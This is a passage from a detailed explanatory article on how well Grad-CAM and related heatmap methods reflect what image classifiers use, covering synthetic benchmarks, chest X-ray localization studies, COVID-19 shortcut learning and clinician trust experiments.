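- In DiPart, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each output pools only the positions above its own photograph. Neighbouring photographs can have some influence through the receptive fields.

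In GridPG, as with annotation scores, heat outside the expected region may be correct. Two breeds of dog share many features, so a dog of one breed can raise the score for the other. In DiFull, any heat outside the right photograph is an error.

For DiFull and DiPart, Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM localized well in GridPG but did worse in DiFull, because it highlighted both photographs when only one could affect the output. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so if both photographs activate the maps equally, its score is about 50% instead of 100%. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also highlighted both photographs, but LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, did not.

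Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is an artificial setup. In an ordinary ResNet-18, global average pooling would let both dogs raise the score, so highlighting both with Grad-CAM would be correct. DiFull also checks only whether a method puts heat on regions that cannot affect the score, not whether it divides the heat correctly within the photograph that does. Plain gradients pass almost perfectly because they are zero wherever the network is disconnected, however noisy they are elsewhere.

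### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while many gradient methods trace the output back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues call the first task much easier, so they ran every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

Most of Grad-CAM's advantage in GridPG disappeared when two pixel methods, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, were applied at the last layer, where they localized about as well as Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one, and Input × Gradient multiplies each value by its gradient. The Input × Gradient result is expected on ResNet-18 because the method, applied to feature maps and summed over the channels, has the same formula as HiResCAM, which matches Grad-CAM when pooling follows. At the input,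 Grad-CAM's median score on VGG-11 was below that of a uniform map.

Blurring also accounts for some of the difference. When Rao and colleagues smoothed the Integrated Gradients maps at the input of VGG-11, the maps localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explained the whole network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports the same trends on seven networks, including the much deeper ResNet-152. Grad-CAM localized poorly except near the last layer.

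### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds by Hesse and colleagues, avoids the replacement problem. Its 50 species differ in their combinations of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a beak, the software renders the bird again without one. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the image of a beakless bird resembles images the network was trained on.

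Hesse and colleagues add up the heat on each part and run three groups of tests. Completeness tests check whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction and whether the heatmap leaves out irrelevant parts. Correctness tests rank the parts by heat and compare that with their ranking by how far the class score falls when each is removed. Contrastivity tests check whether the heat moves to the right parts when the class changes.

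Grad-CAM seemed to work better on the two convolutional networks tested, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, than on ViT-B/16. Its maps tended to be incomplete, possibly because the grid is coarse and the parts are small. Every method was weak on correctness, as heatmaps often found the important parts but didn't reliably show which mattered more. Some of this weakness may come from the test, since removing one part at a time understates the importance of parts that can substitute for each other.

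Domeniconi and colleagues tested the scores themselves on FunnyBirds and on their own images of six geometric shapes against crowded backgrounds. The backgrounds carried no information about the class, and the networks were about 99% accurate, so any heat there should be wrong. Of all the scores, average drop agreed least with the known answers on both datasets. ROAD, which compares the probability after removing the least important pixels with the probability after removing the most important ones, did much better. ARCC, their version of ADCC that replaces average drop with ROAD, did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on the birds. However, they applied the class activation methods at an early layer and did not test plain Grad-CAM.

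### Randomization tests

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no masking. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM passes this check because its heatmaps change.

This is a weak guarantee, because a wrong heatmap can also change when the weights do. In the earlier example with one feature map, Grad-CAM's brightest cell was the lower left, which has no effect on the score. If random weights of −1, 1, −2 and 0 replace the trained ones, the channel weight changes from 1 to −0.5 and the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. The heatmap depends on the weights, but it was already wrong with the trained ones.

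Ahmed and Syfullah cite a randomization check and deletion and insertion tests as confirmation that their sign language network relies on the signing hand. Only the deletion and insertion tests address that claim, because the randomization check would give the same result if the network relied on the background and the heatmap highlighted it.

### Which claims hold up

In most tests, Grad-CAM's bright regions matter more to the output than arbitrary ones. This holds for deletion on all six of Poppi and colleagues' networks and for three of the four replacements in the MRI study, but not for black patches. The MRI study also supports the claim that the heatmap is specific to a class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, the deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random order.

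Grad-CAM's ranking against other methods is much less stable. Score-CAM had a higher ADCC than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and the three ResNets, but a lower one on both ResNeXt networks, whose design is related to that of the ResNets. HiResCAM doesn't highlight regions that the network can't use, but it did worse than Grad-CAM on the MRI scans.

The tests do not generally support the idea that brighter regions influenced the prediction more, or that the network used every bright region. If a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, brightness does measure the influence of each grid cell in the last convolutional layer. This follows from the algebra, so it holds whatever score the heatmap gets on a masking test.

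## Heatmaps compared with radiologists' annotations

Class activation heatmaps entered radiology with CheXNet, a 2017 network for reading chest X-rays. Researchers have since used them and similar heatmaps on retinal photographs, CT scans and electrocardiograms, with models that predict conditions such as anaemia and appendicitis. The maps are also used in commercial products. By 2022, many of the large companies that sell chest X-ray software were showing users where in the image a suspected finding lay.

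Heatmaps are supposed to let clinicians check that the network relied on the disease and not on something irrelevant in the image, which requires faithfulness. They are also supposed to point clinicians to the right place, which requires only localization. Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines tests localization directly, but it tests faithfulness only under assumptions about the model.

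### How Saporta and colleagues set up the comparison

The most thorough comparison is *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022). It uses CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and covers ten findings. These range from large findings that are always in the same place, such as an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), to small ones that can be anywhere in the lungs, such as a lung lesion. They also include "support devices", which are objects such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes.

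Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4) and the other four methods on DenseNet121 only.

Each heatmap was an average over many networks. Saporta and colleagues describe ensembles of 30 networks per architecture, but according to their methods section, they trained with four ways of handling uncertain labels, saved 30 versions of the network for each, and picked the ten best of these 120 versions for every finding. A single network had a lower IoU than the ensemble for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six, so software that runs only one network would probably do worse than the published results.

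Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines of the findings on the test set, 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three others, with 9 to 18 years of experience, outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark. Even for cardiomegaly, the easiest finding, the IoU was only 0.72, because radiologists use their own judgment about where a finding ends.

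Saporta and colleagues turned each heatmap into an outline using Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates the values into a high and a low group. Tuning the cut-offs on validation images instead did not significantly change the results against the benchmark. For the hit rate, they used the heatmap's highest point, as in the pointing game.

The comparison favored the heatmaps by counting only images with both a heatmap outline and a reference outline, so that a missed diagnosis wouldn't lower the localization score. This was reasonable because the benchmark radiologists knew which findings were present. But a doctor using the software gets no useful heatmap for a finding the network has missed.

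### Grad-CAM against the human benchmark

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally localized the findings best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the radiologists.

| Grad-CAM compared with the benchmark | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| 95% confidence interval | 18.2% to 29.6% | 23.1% to 35.5% |
| Lung lesion | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
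| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

These are relative differences, so a Grad-CAM IoU of 0.38 would be 24% lower than a benchmark of 0.50. The averages also cover a wide range of results. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 65.9% lower than the radiologists'. Since a hit rate can't exceed 100%, Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the lesion at most about 34% of the time.

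Good classification did not guarantee good localization. For support devices, the network had an AUROC of 0.969, which means it scored an X-ray with a device higher than one without in 96.9% of random pairs. Yet its heatmaps had an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 35.5%, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 90%.

Grad-CAM had the better IoU on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). On consolidation, its IoU was 128.1% higher than the radiologists' benchmark, mostly because the radiologists agreed so little with each other. IoU can't exceed 1, so if Grad-CAM's was 2.28 times the benchmark, the benchmark was at most 0.44. The borders of a consolidation are often vague, and a large blob may overlap the reference better than another doctor's careful outline. Grad-CAM had no significant advantage in hit rate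 on either finding.

The benchmark may also be lower than the agreement between radiologists at a single hospital. The three benchmark radiologists were certified in Vietnam, and Saporta and colleagues note that training differs between institutions and countries. If this difference lowered the radiologists' scores, the gap between Grad-CAM and an expert colleague is larger than the table shows.

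### Small and elongated findings

Saporta and colleagues looked through the images with a radiologist and saw that the heatmaps tended to be too large, ignored anatomical borders and often merged separate patches of disease into one area. They then tested whether the shape of a finding predicted Grad-CAM's IoU, scaling each feature from 0 (its lowest value) to 1 (its highest).

| Feature of the finding | Change in IoU from lowest to highest value |
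|---|---|
| Size | +0.566 |
| Elongation | −0.425 |
| Irregular shape (share of the smallest enclosing rectangle left empty) | −0.256 |
| Number of separate instances | −0.115, not significant |

Each regression used one feature, so the effects overlap. A catheter is both small in area and elongated.

Saporta and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is the coarse grid, which they give as 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray that is usually about 2,000 pixels wide. A simple calculation supports this. Each cell is about 143 pixels wide. If a tube 20 pixels wide runs straight down through seven cells, a heatmap that marked exactly those cells would be as good as the grid allows, but its IoU would be only 20 / 143, or 0.14. That is close to the 0.163 measured for support devices, so the low IoU is weak evidence that the network used the wrong part of the image.

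The grid also lowers the hit rate for thin tubes, because interpolation tends to put the heatmap's highest point at the centre of a grid cell, and a tube may pass to one side of it. But lung lesions are usually compact, so the grid is a less likely explanation for their low hit rate.

### Does confidence help?

Saporta and colleagues also found that the heatmaps matched the radiologists' annotations more closely when the network was more confident. The rank correlation between the predicted probability and the IoU was 0.285 across all ten findings and 0.690 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network confidently makes a positive prediction.

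The link between confidence and IoU comes partly from how the analysis was done. Before computing the IoU, Saporta and colleagues blanked the heatmap whenever the model's predicted probability was below a threshold chosen for that finding. A blank map has an IoU of 0 with any outlined finding, so low confidence could automatically produce a low IoU on X-rays where the finding was present. The hit-rate analysis used only X-rays where the finding was present, and in it higher confidence went with better localization for only four of the ten findings. That is too little to justify a general rule that confident predictions have trustworthy maps.

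### A poor model or a poor map

A low score could mean that the network used the wrong part of the X-ray, that the heatmap misrepresented what it used, or both. Saporta and colleagues say their results can't distinguish these cases. They call rejecting a good network because of a bad heatmap a "nightmare scenario", and they conclude that heatmaps shouldn't be used to judge which part of an image a model uses.

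Saporta and colleagues' best combination was Grad-CAM on DenseNet121, where the method is exact at the layer just before the pooling. If they used that layer, averaging the gradients can't have put heat in the wrong cell. Errors could still come from stretching the cells over the image, from the cut-off, or from the network itself. Even an exact map would have a low IoU if the network recognized an enlarged heart from its left border alone.

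The study also doesn't rule out the opposite error, in which a heatmap scores well without following the individual patient's disease. Hearts are in roughly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so a fixed blob over the usual position would overlap most enlarged hearts. Saporta and colleagues mention that effusions and enlarged hearts have similar positions from one X-ray to the next while lesions vary, but they leave the effect of this for future work. The study didn't include a fixed template for comparison, so we don't know how much of Grad-CAM's success on findings with a consistent position came from the individual image.

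### Comparing heatmaps with the average patient

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad made that comparison in an audit of vision-language models, which answer questions or write text about an image. The audit was accepted at MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing. It covers MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, which can read X-rays, as well as the general model LLaVA and a medical version of it.

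The audit's heatmaps were attention maps, according to a Russian-language account, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*. The audit's results therefore don't carry over directly to Grad-CAM. The researchers used three public datasets and an extra group of patients with pneumothorax (air in the chest outside the lung), and compared the models' maps with radiologists' annotations and with simple anatomical templates averaged over many patients. In typical cases, where the disease was in its usual place, the maps were no more accurate than the templates. MAIRA-2's and MedGemma's localization of the disease depended on the individual image only in atypical cases.

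In typical cases, where the disease is in its usual location, a model that finds the disease can't be distinguished from one that just highlights that location. Atypical cases are better evidence, and the results on them are encouraging for two of the four models. A benchmark made up mostly of typical cases would give all four models credit for highlighting the usual location, whether or not they had found the disease.

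The New Indian Express reports another result that fits this explanation. Localization got worse when the researchers removed information about the diagnosis. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. A model that has the word "cardiomegaly" can mark the middle of the chest, where the heart is, without using the image. The pattern in a class activation map, by contrast, still comes from the X-ray.

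Chatbots similarly tend to give a finding's usual position when asked for its location in words. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, laid a grid over X-rays and asked three models which cell contained a given finding. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position but struggled with those whose position varies from patient to patient. The test used no heatmaps, so this tendency is not just a fault of attention maps.

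In another part of the Hyderabad audit, two radiologists judged the heatmaps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap with the annotations, but both radiologists rated MedGemma higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap could be more useful than a tight one because a radiologist also needs to examine the area around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends.

That may be right, but two readers is a very small sample, and people can like a heatmap for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, as they did in the crowd study by Draelos and Carin. MAIRA-2's higher overlap may also come partly from its training. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that MAIRA-2 normally gives locations as box coordinates instead of a heatmap. Learning to produce boxes could have brought its attention closer to annotated regions.

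### Newer models and the CheXlocalize outlines

Saporta and colleagues published 643 expert outlines on 234 validation X-rays as the CheXlocalize dataset, which other researchers now use to test newer models. *XBench* (2025) tested seven models that match images with text and found that they localized large, well-defined findings reasonably well but still did much worse on small or diffuse ones.

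Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, also tested which parts of an X-ray the model's answer depends on. They covered each patch in turn, recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and correlated the resulting map with the attention heatmap.

For three versions of MedGemma, the rank correlation between attention and influence was between −0.17 and −0.05 on one dataset of annotated X-rays, and about +0.06 on another. Because the sign changes with the dataset, it is safer to say that the two were almost unrelated than to stress the negative values, as Sadanandan and Behzadan do. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any influence for its heatmap to show.

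To check their method, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers. Both classifiers scored significantly better with the CheXlocalize outlines than with shuffled ones, so Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the failure to the language models' heatmaps rather than to the test. The scores show a less clear contrast between the classifiers and the language models.

| Heatmap, on the CheXlocalize outlines | Highest point inside the outline | Share of heat inside |
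|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, DenseNet121 classifier | 37.5% | 20.9% |
| Attention, MedGemma with the most fine-tuning | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Attention, LLaVA-RAD | 0.2% | – |
| Attention, Qwen3-VL (a general model) | 0.0% | – |

On these two measures, the best MedGemma heatmaps did at least as well as Grad-CAM. The evidence against them therefore comes from the covering test, but Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report that test's correlations for the classifiers. They also ran an insertion test on the DenseNet, where Grad-CAM scored 0.690 and a random order scored 0.666, a statistically significant but tiny difference. So the study gives good reason to distrust attention maps from these language models, but only weak evidence that Grad-CAM is much better on the classifiers.

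A model can use the right region even when no reliable heatmap shows it. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a chest X-ray model that doesn't expose the attention between text and image. Covering the annotated box affected the model much more than covering a random region of the same size. This held on one dataset but not on another, so the finding applies only to certain X-rays.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, still presents attention maps as a way to see where an answer came from. It sensibly warns that they shouldn't be read as "a direct delineation of pathology". When the maps miss the annotated region on bone and joint X-rays, it likens this to a search error, as if the model had failed to look there. But the covering tests on other models suggest that the model may have used the region and the attention map failed to show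 it.

### One patient's heatmap

Ghassemi and colleagues objected in 2021 to using methods like these to explain individual predictions. The results above strongly support their objection. Suppose a network reports an enlarged heart and the heatmap covers the heart. The network may have used the width of the heart or a pacemaker lying over it, and the coarse map could look the same either way. If the heatmap covers the abdomen instead, the doctor can't tell whether the network used the wrong evidence or the map misplaced the right evidence. Neither map gives the doctor a good reason to accept or reject the prediction.

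Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped lead the work with Saporta, similarly says in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* that heatmaps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The article says clinical practices already use them for quality assurance, and advises caution there too.

The best defence of heatmaps is that they can show a busy doctor where to look first, even if they explain nothing. For that purpose, a coarse map only has to be near the disease. In a German experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, doctors who weren't radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately after receiving AI annotations. This supports marking findings for doctors in general, but it doesn't show that class activation maps mark them well enough.

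Grad-CAM did worst on small lung lesions, where help would be most valuable because, unlike the heart, they are easy to overlook. The map's highest point was off the lesion in about two thirds of cases or more, so it could draw a doctor's eye away from the lesion. A detector trained on outlines would probably work better, as it did for photographs in the experiments of Choe and colleagues.

The objection has less force when developers look at heatmaps from hundreds of patients. If many are bright over a label in the corner of the image, the developers have a reason to cover the label and check whether the predictions change. They are then using the heatmaps only to choose what to test, so misleading heatmaps lead to an unnecessary experiment.

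## Heatmaps as reassurance in COVID-19 imaging

In 2020 and 2021, researchers published hundreds of papers on using machine learning to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and reviewed 61 in detail. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use.

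Many COVID-19 imaging papers promised explanations as well as accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the approach of six published models, and three of the six papers mention explainability or interpretability in their titles. A heatmap that highlights the lungs seems to address the worry that the network has learned something other than the disease.

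Bassi and Attux, for example, used one network to segment X-rays and a second to classify them as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that, according to the heatmaps, areas radiologists consider important for COVID-19 also influenced the classifier's output. The heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which is not a class activation method. Bassi and Attux also found signs of dataset bias, even though the heatmaps looked right.

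Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images for the automatic detection*, prepared more than 79,500 X-rays in three ways, one of which kept only the lungs. That version had an accuracy of 91.5%, and they called it the "worst but most explainable" of the three. Models given the other versions may have done better by using something outside the lungs, though errors in isolating the lungs could also explain the difference. If an image contains only lungs, a heatmap over the lungs is little evidence of good reasoning, because there is almost nothing else to highlight.

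### How the source of an image gave away the diagnosis

Most of these models had the same problem with their data:

1. The researchers took COVID-19 images from one collection and images of healthy people or other diseases from another.
2. The collections differed in many ways unrelated to COVID-19, such as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the contrast, the image borders, the patient's position and the patient's age. Each difference could reveal the label.
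3. Training rewarded the network for any feature that separated the two groups, whether or not it had to do with the lungs.
4. The test images came from the same collections, so the network could use the same cues and still score well.
5. At a new hospital, patients with and without COVID-19 go through the same X-ray machines, so many of these cues no longer reveal the diagnosis.

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several such datasets. Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 X-rays from a public repository with 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays, and reported an accuracy of 98%. If the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, a network could have come close to that accuracy by telling adults from children. COVID-Net, trained on 183 COVID-19 images and thousands of others, reached 92%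 accuracy. Karim and colleagues later added new images to COVID-Net's dataset because the healthy images already in it were children's scans.

Castiglioni and colleagues instead collected their own images of both groups, and their model had an AUROC of 0.80. Maguolo and Nanni point out that this is much worse than other published results, but that the model couldn't succeed by recognizing which dataset an image came from.

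### Classifying X-rays without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested how much a network could learn from the parts of a chest X-ray outside the lungs. They scaled each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the middle with a black 300-by-300-pixel square, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet to recognize which of four collections an image came from. One held the COVID-19 images, 144 at the time, and another held children's X-rays.

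For each pair of collections, the AUROC was between 0.928 and 0.999, where guessing would give 0.5. The network correctly classified only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images, but it rarely misclassified other images as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the COVID-19 collection had few distinctive features because doctors around the world had contributed to it, while the other collections were easy to recognize. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images lowered the results only slightly.

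In a second experiment, again with the lungs covered, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections and tested it on the third. The AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. It was lowest when they tested it on the children's X-rays, which looked so unlike the other negative images that the network tended to rate them as more likely to be COVID-19 than the real cases.

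These experiments prove that a model could have used the shortcut, but not that any published model did. Still, a diagnostic model's high accuracy is weak evidence that it recognizes the disease if a network does about as well with most of the lungs hidden. Maguolo and Nanni therefore want every result on the COVID-19 collection to be reported with a baseline that only detects which source an image came from.

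### What the COVID-19 networks relied on

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether models trained in the usual way did use such shortcuts. They built two datasets and trained a DenseNet-121 on each:

| | COVID-19 images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 X-rays of 262 patients, from publications and websites | 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, from one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in Valencia |

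The numbers are for the full collections, before DeGrave and colleagues removed unsuitable images such as side views. Dataset I resembles the data used for the published models. Dataset II was supposed to be better because both groups came from the same region.

The network trained on Dataset I did well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance is measured as AUROC above the 0.5 expected from guessing, a fall from 1.00 to 0.75 would be a loss of half. The network trained on Dataset II also did well on test images from Dataset II and badly on Dataset I, so using images from a single region didn't solve the problem.

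DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on outside images. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because some patients who test positive have normal-looking lungs, which might have made Dataset II harder.

DeGrave and colleagues exposed the shortcuts with Expected Gradients rather than class activation maps. Expected Gradients extends Integrated Gradients by averaging over many reference images instead of using just one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

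The second method was a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that learn to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed how opaque the lungs were, as real disease does, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifier reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

DeGrave and colleagues then changed the images by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided the positive image's by about 280 (a decrease of 5.63). Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the negative image's odds more, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive ones, multiplied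 the odds by about 700.

These are single examples, but they show directly that the output depended on the markers and the shoulders, which a heatmap alone can't show. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. They reason that some shortcuts, such as patient position, also work at other hospitals, so part of the remaining half may come from shortcuts too. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how large that part is.

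### Why heatmaps over the lungs were convincing

A paper has room for only a few heatmaps, and readers usually can't tell how the researchers chose them. The COVID-Net test set had 31 COVID-19 images, so even if only one in ten produced a heatmap over the lungs, the researchers would have three good examples to print.

Choosing the example heatmaps at random would help, but three are too few. If a network relied on a marker in 20% of images and the heatmaps always showed this, three random heatmaps would all look fine 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the heatmaps are suspicious, a reader would need to check 59 random ones and find none suspicious.

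A coarse heatmap can also easily look right on a chest X-ray, because the lungs fill much of the image and are in nearly the same place in every patient. On a 7 by 7 grid, a small marker near the shoulder may share a cell with the top of the lung. Rough overlap with the lungs is therefore even weaker evidence that a network has found the disease than overlap with outlined findings, which Saporta and colleagues measured.

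Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, an early dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in the three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness affects the lungs as much as the rest of the picture, so a network that relied on it could produce a faithful heatmap over the lungs, and isolating the lungs would not remove the cue.

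Researchers who compare heatmaps with the lungs also need a rule for what counts as failure. Without one, they can take heat on the lungs as a sign of good reasoning and dismiss heat on the diaphragm as blur. They could decide in advance how much heat outside the lungs would count against the model, then measure it on a random sample of images. As a control, they could make the same heatmaps for a network trained only to recognize the source of an image. If those maps also cover the lungs, then heat on the lungs can't rule out that the COVID-19 network is recognizing the source too.

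### When a heatmap does reveal a shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues' results also support using heatmaps. Their maps highlighted the markers and shoulders, and the experiments confirmed that both mattered. Testing on outside images alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not what. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be required before such models are used in clinics.

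Grad-CAM can also reveal a shortcut, at least when the cue is well away from the lungs. Researchers at the University of Michigan trained a network to predict a patient's age from a chest X-ray and presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. In an example from the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, which a careful reader could have recognized as irrelevant to pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have.

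### Do heatmaps protect clinicians from bad advice?

The example comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

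Each participant first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. Participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). According to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps over the X-ray, shown whenever the model scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100.

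Each biased model followed a simple rule, according to the University of Michigan's entry for the same trial. One always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always predicted COPD when the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. Each participant encountered only one of these biases.

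Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse, but they clearly didn't prevent all of it. The difference was about as small with the standard model, at 1.5 points, so there is no sign that heatmaps were particularly useful for catching errors.

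The filter is hard to show on any heatmap because, like sharpness, it affects the whole image. Bone density is easier to locate, but a clinician still has to know that a heatmap over the bones is a reason to distrust the prediction. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The original Grad-CAM trust study could not have revealed this problem because it left out misclassified images.

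*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment that compared advice with and without marks on the image. Here too, participants received only correct advice, so the experiment can show whether marks help doctors use good advice, but not whether marks help them reject bad advice.

A later experiment, in 2022, did include wrong advice. In it, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI tool. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the others saw a typical X-ray of a patient with that diagnosis for comparison.

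| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong suggestion | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and not statistically significant, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Physicians also followed suggestions more quickly when they saw boxes, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification.

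Three radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand, so the boxes were tidier than Grad-CAM heatmaps and may have been more persuasive. Every physician got some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

Wrong advice can mislead experts even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. To protect clinicians, a heatmap has to overcome their tendency to follow the suggestion, and a plausible-looking heatmap could strengthen that tendency.

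Of seven medical imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive. Higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They found that heatmaps and similar methods tend to improve clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on clinicians' decisions is less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were also associated with better decisions. In the experiment with 220 physicians, however, examples were associated with worse decisions when the advice was right, so it is too early to say that examples should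 replace heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they had to exclude 90 papers because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations.

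## Training models so that their heatmaps match human annotations

If a heatmap shows that a network relies on the letters in the corner of an X-ray, developers can cover the letters or collect better images. They can also try to correct the network by comparing its heatmaps during training with regions that a person has marked, and penalizing the network for heat outside those regions.

### One training step

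The total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$$

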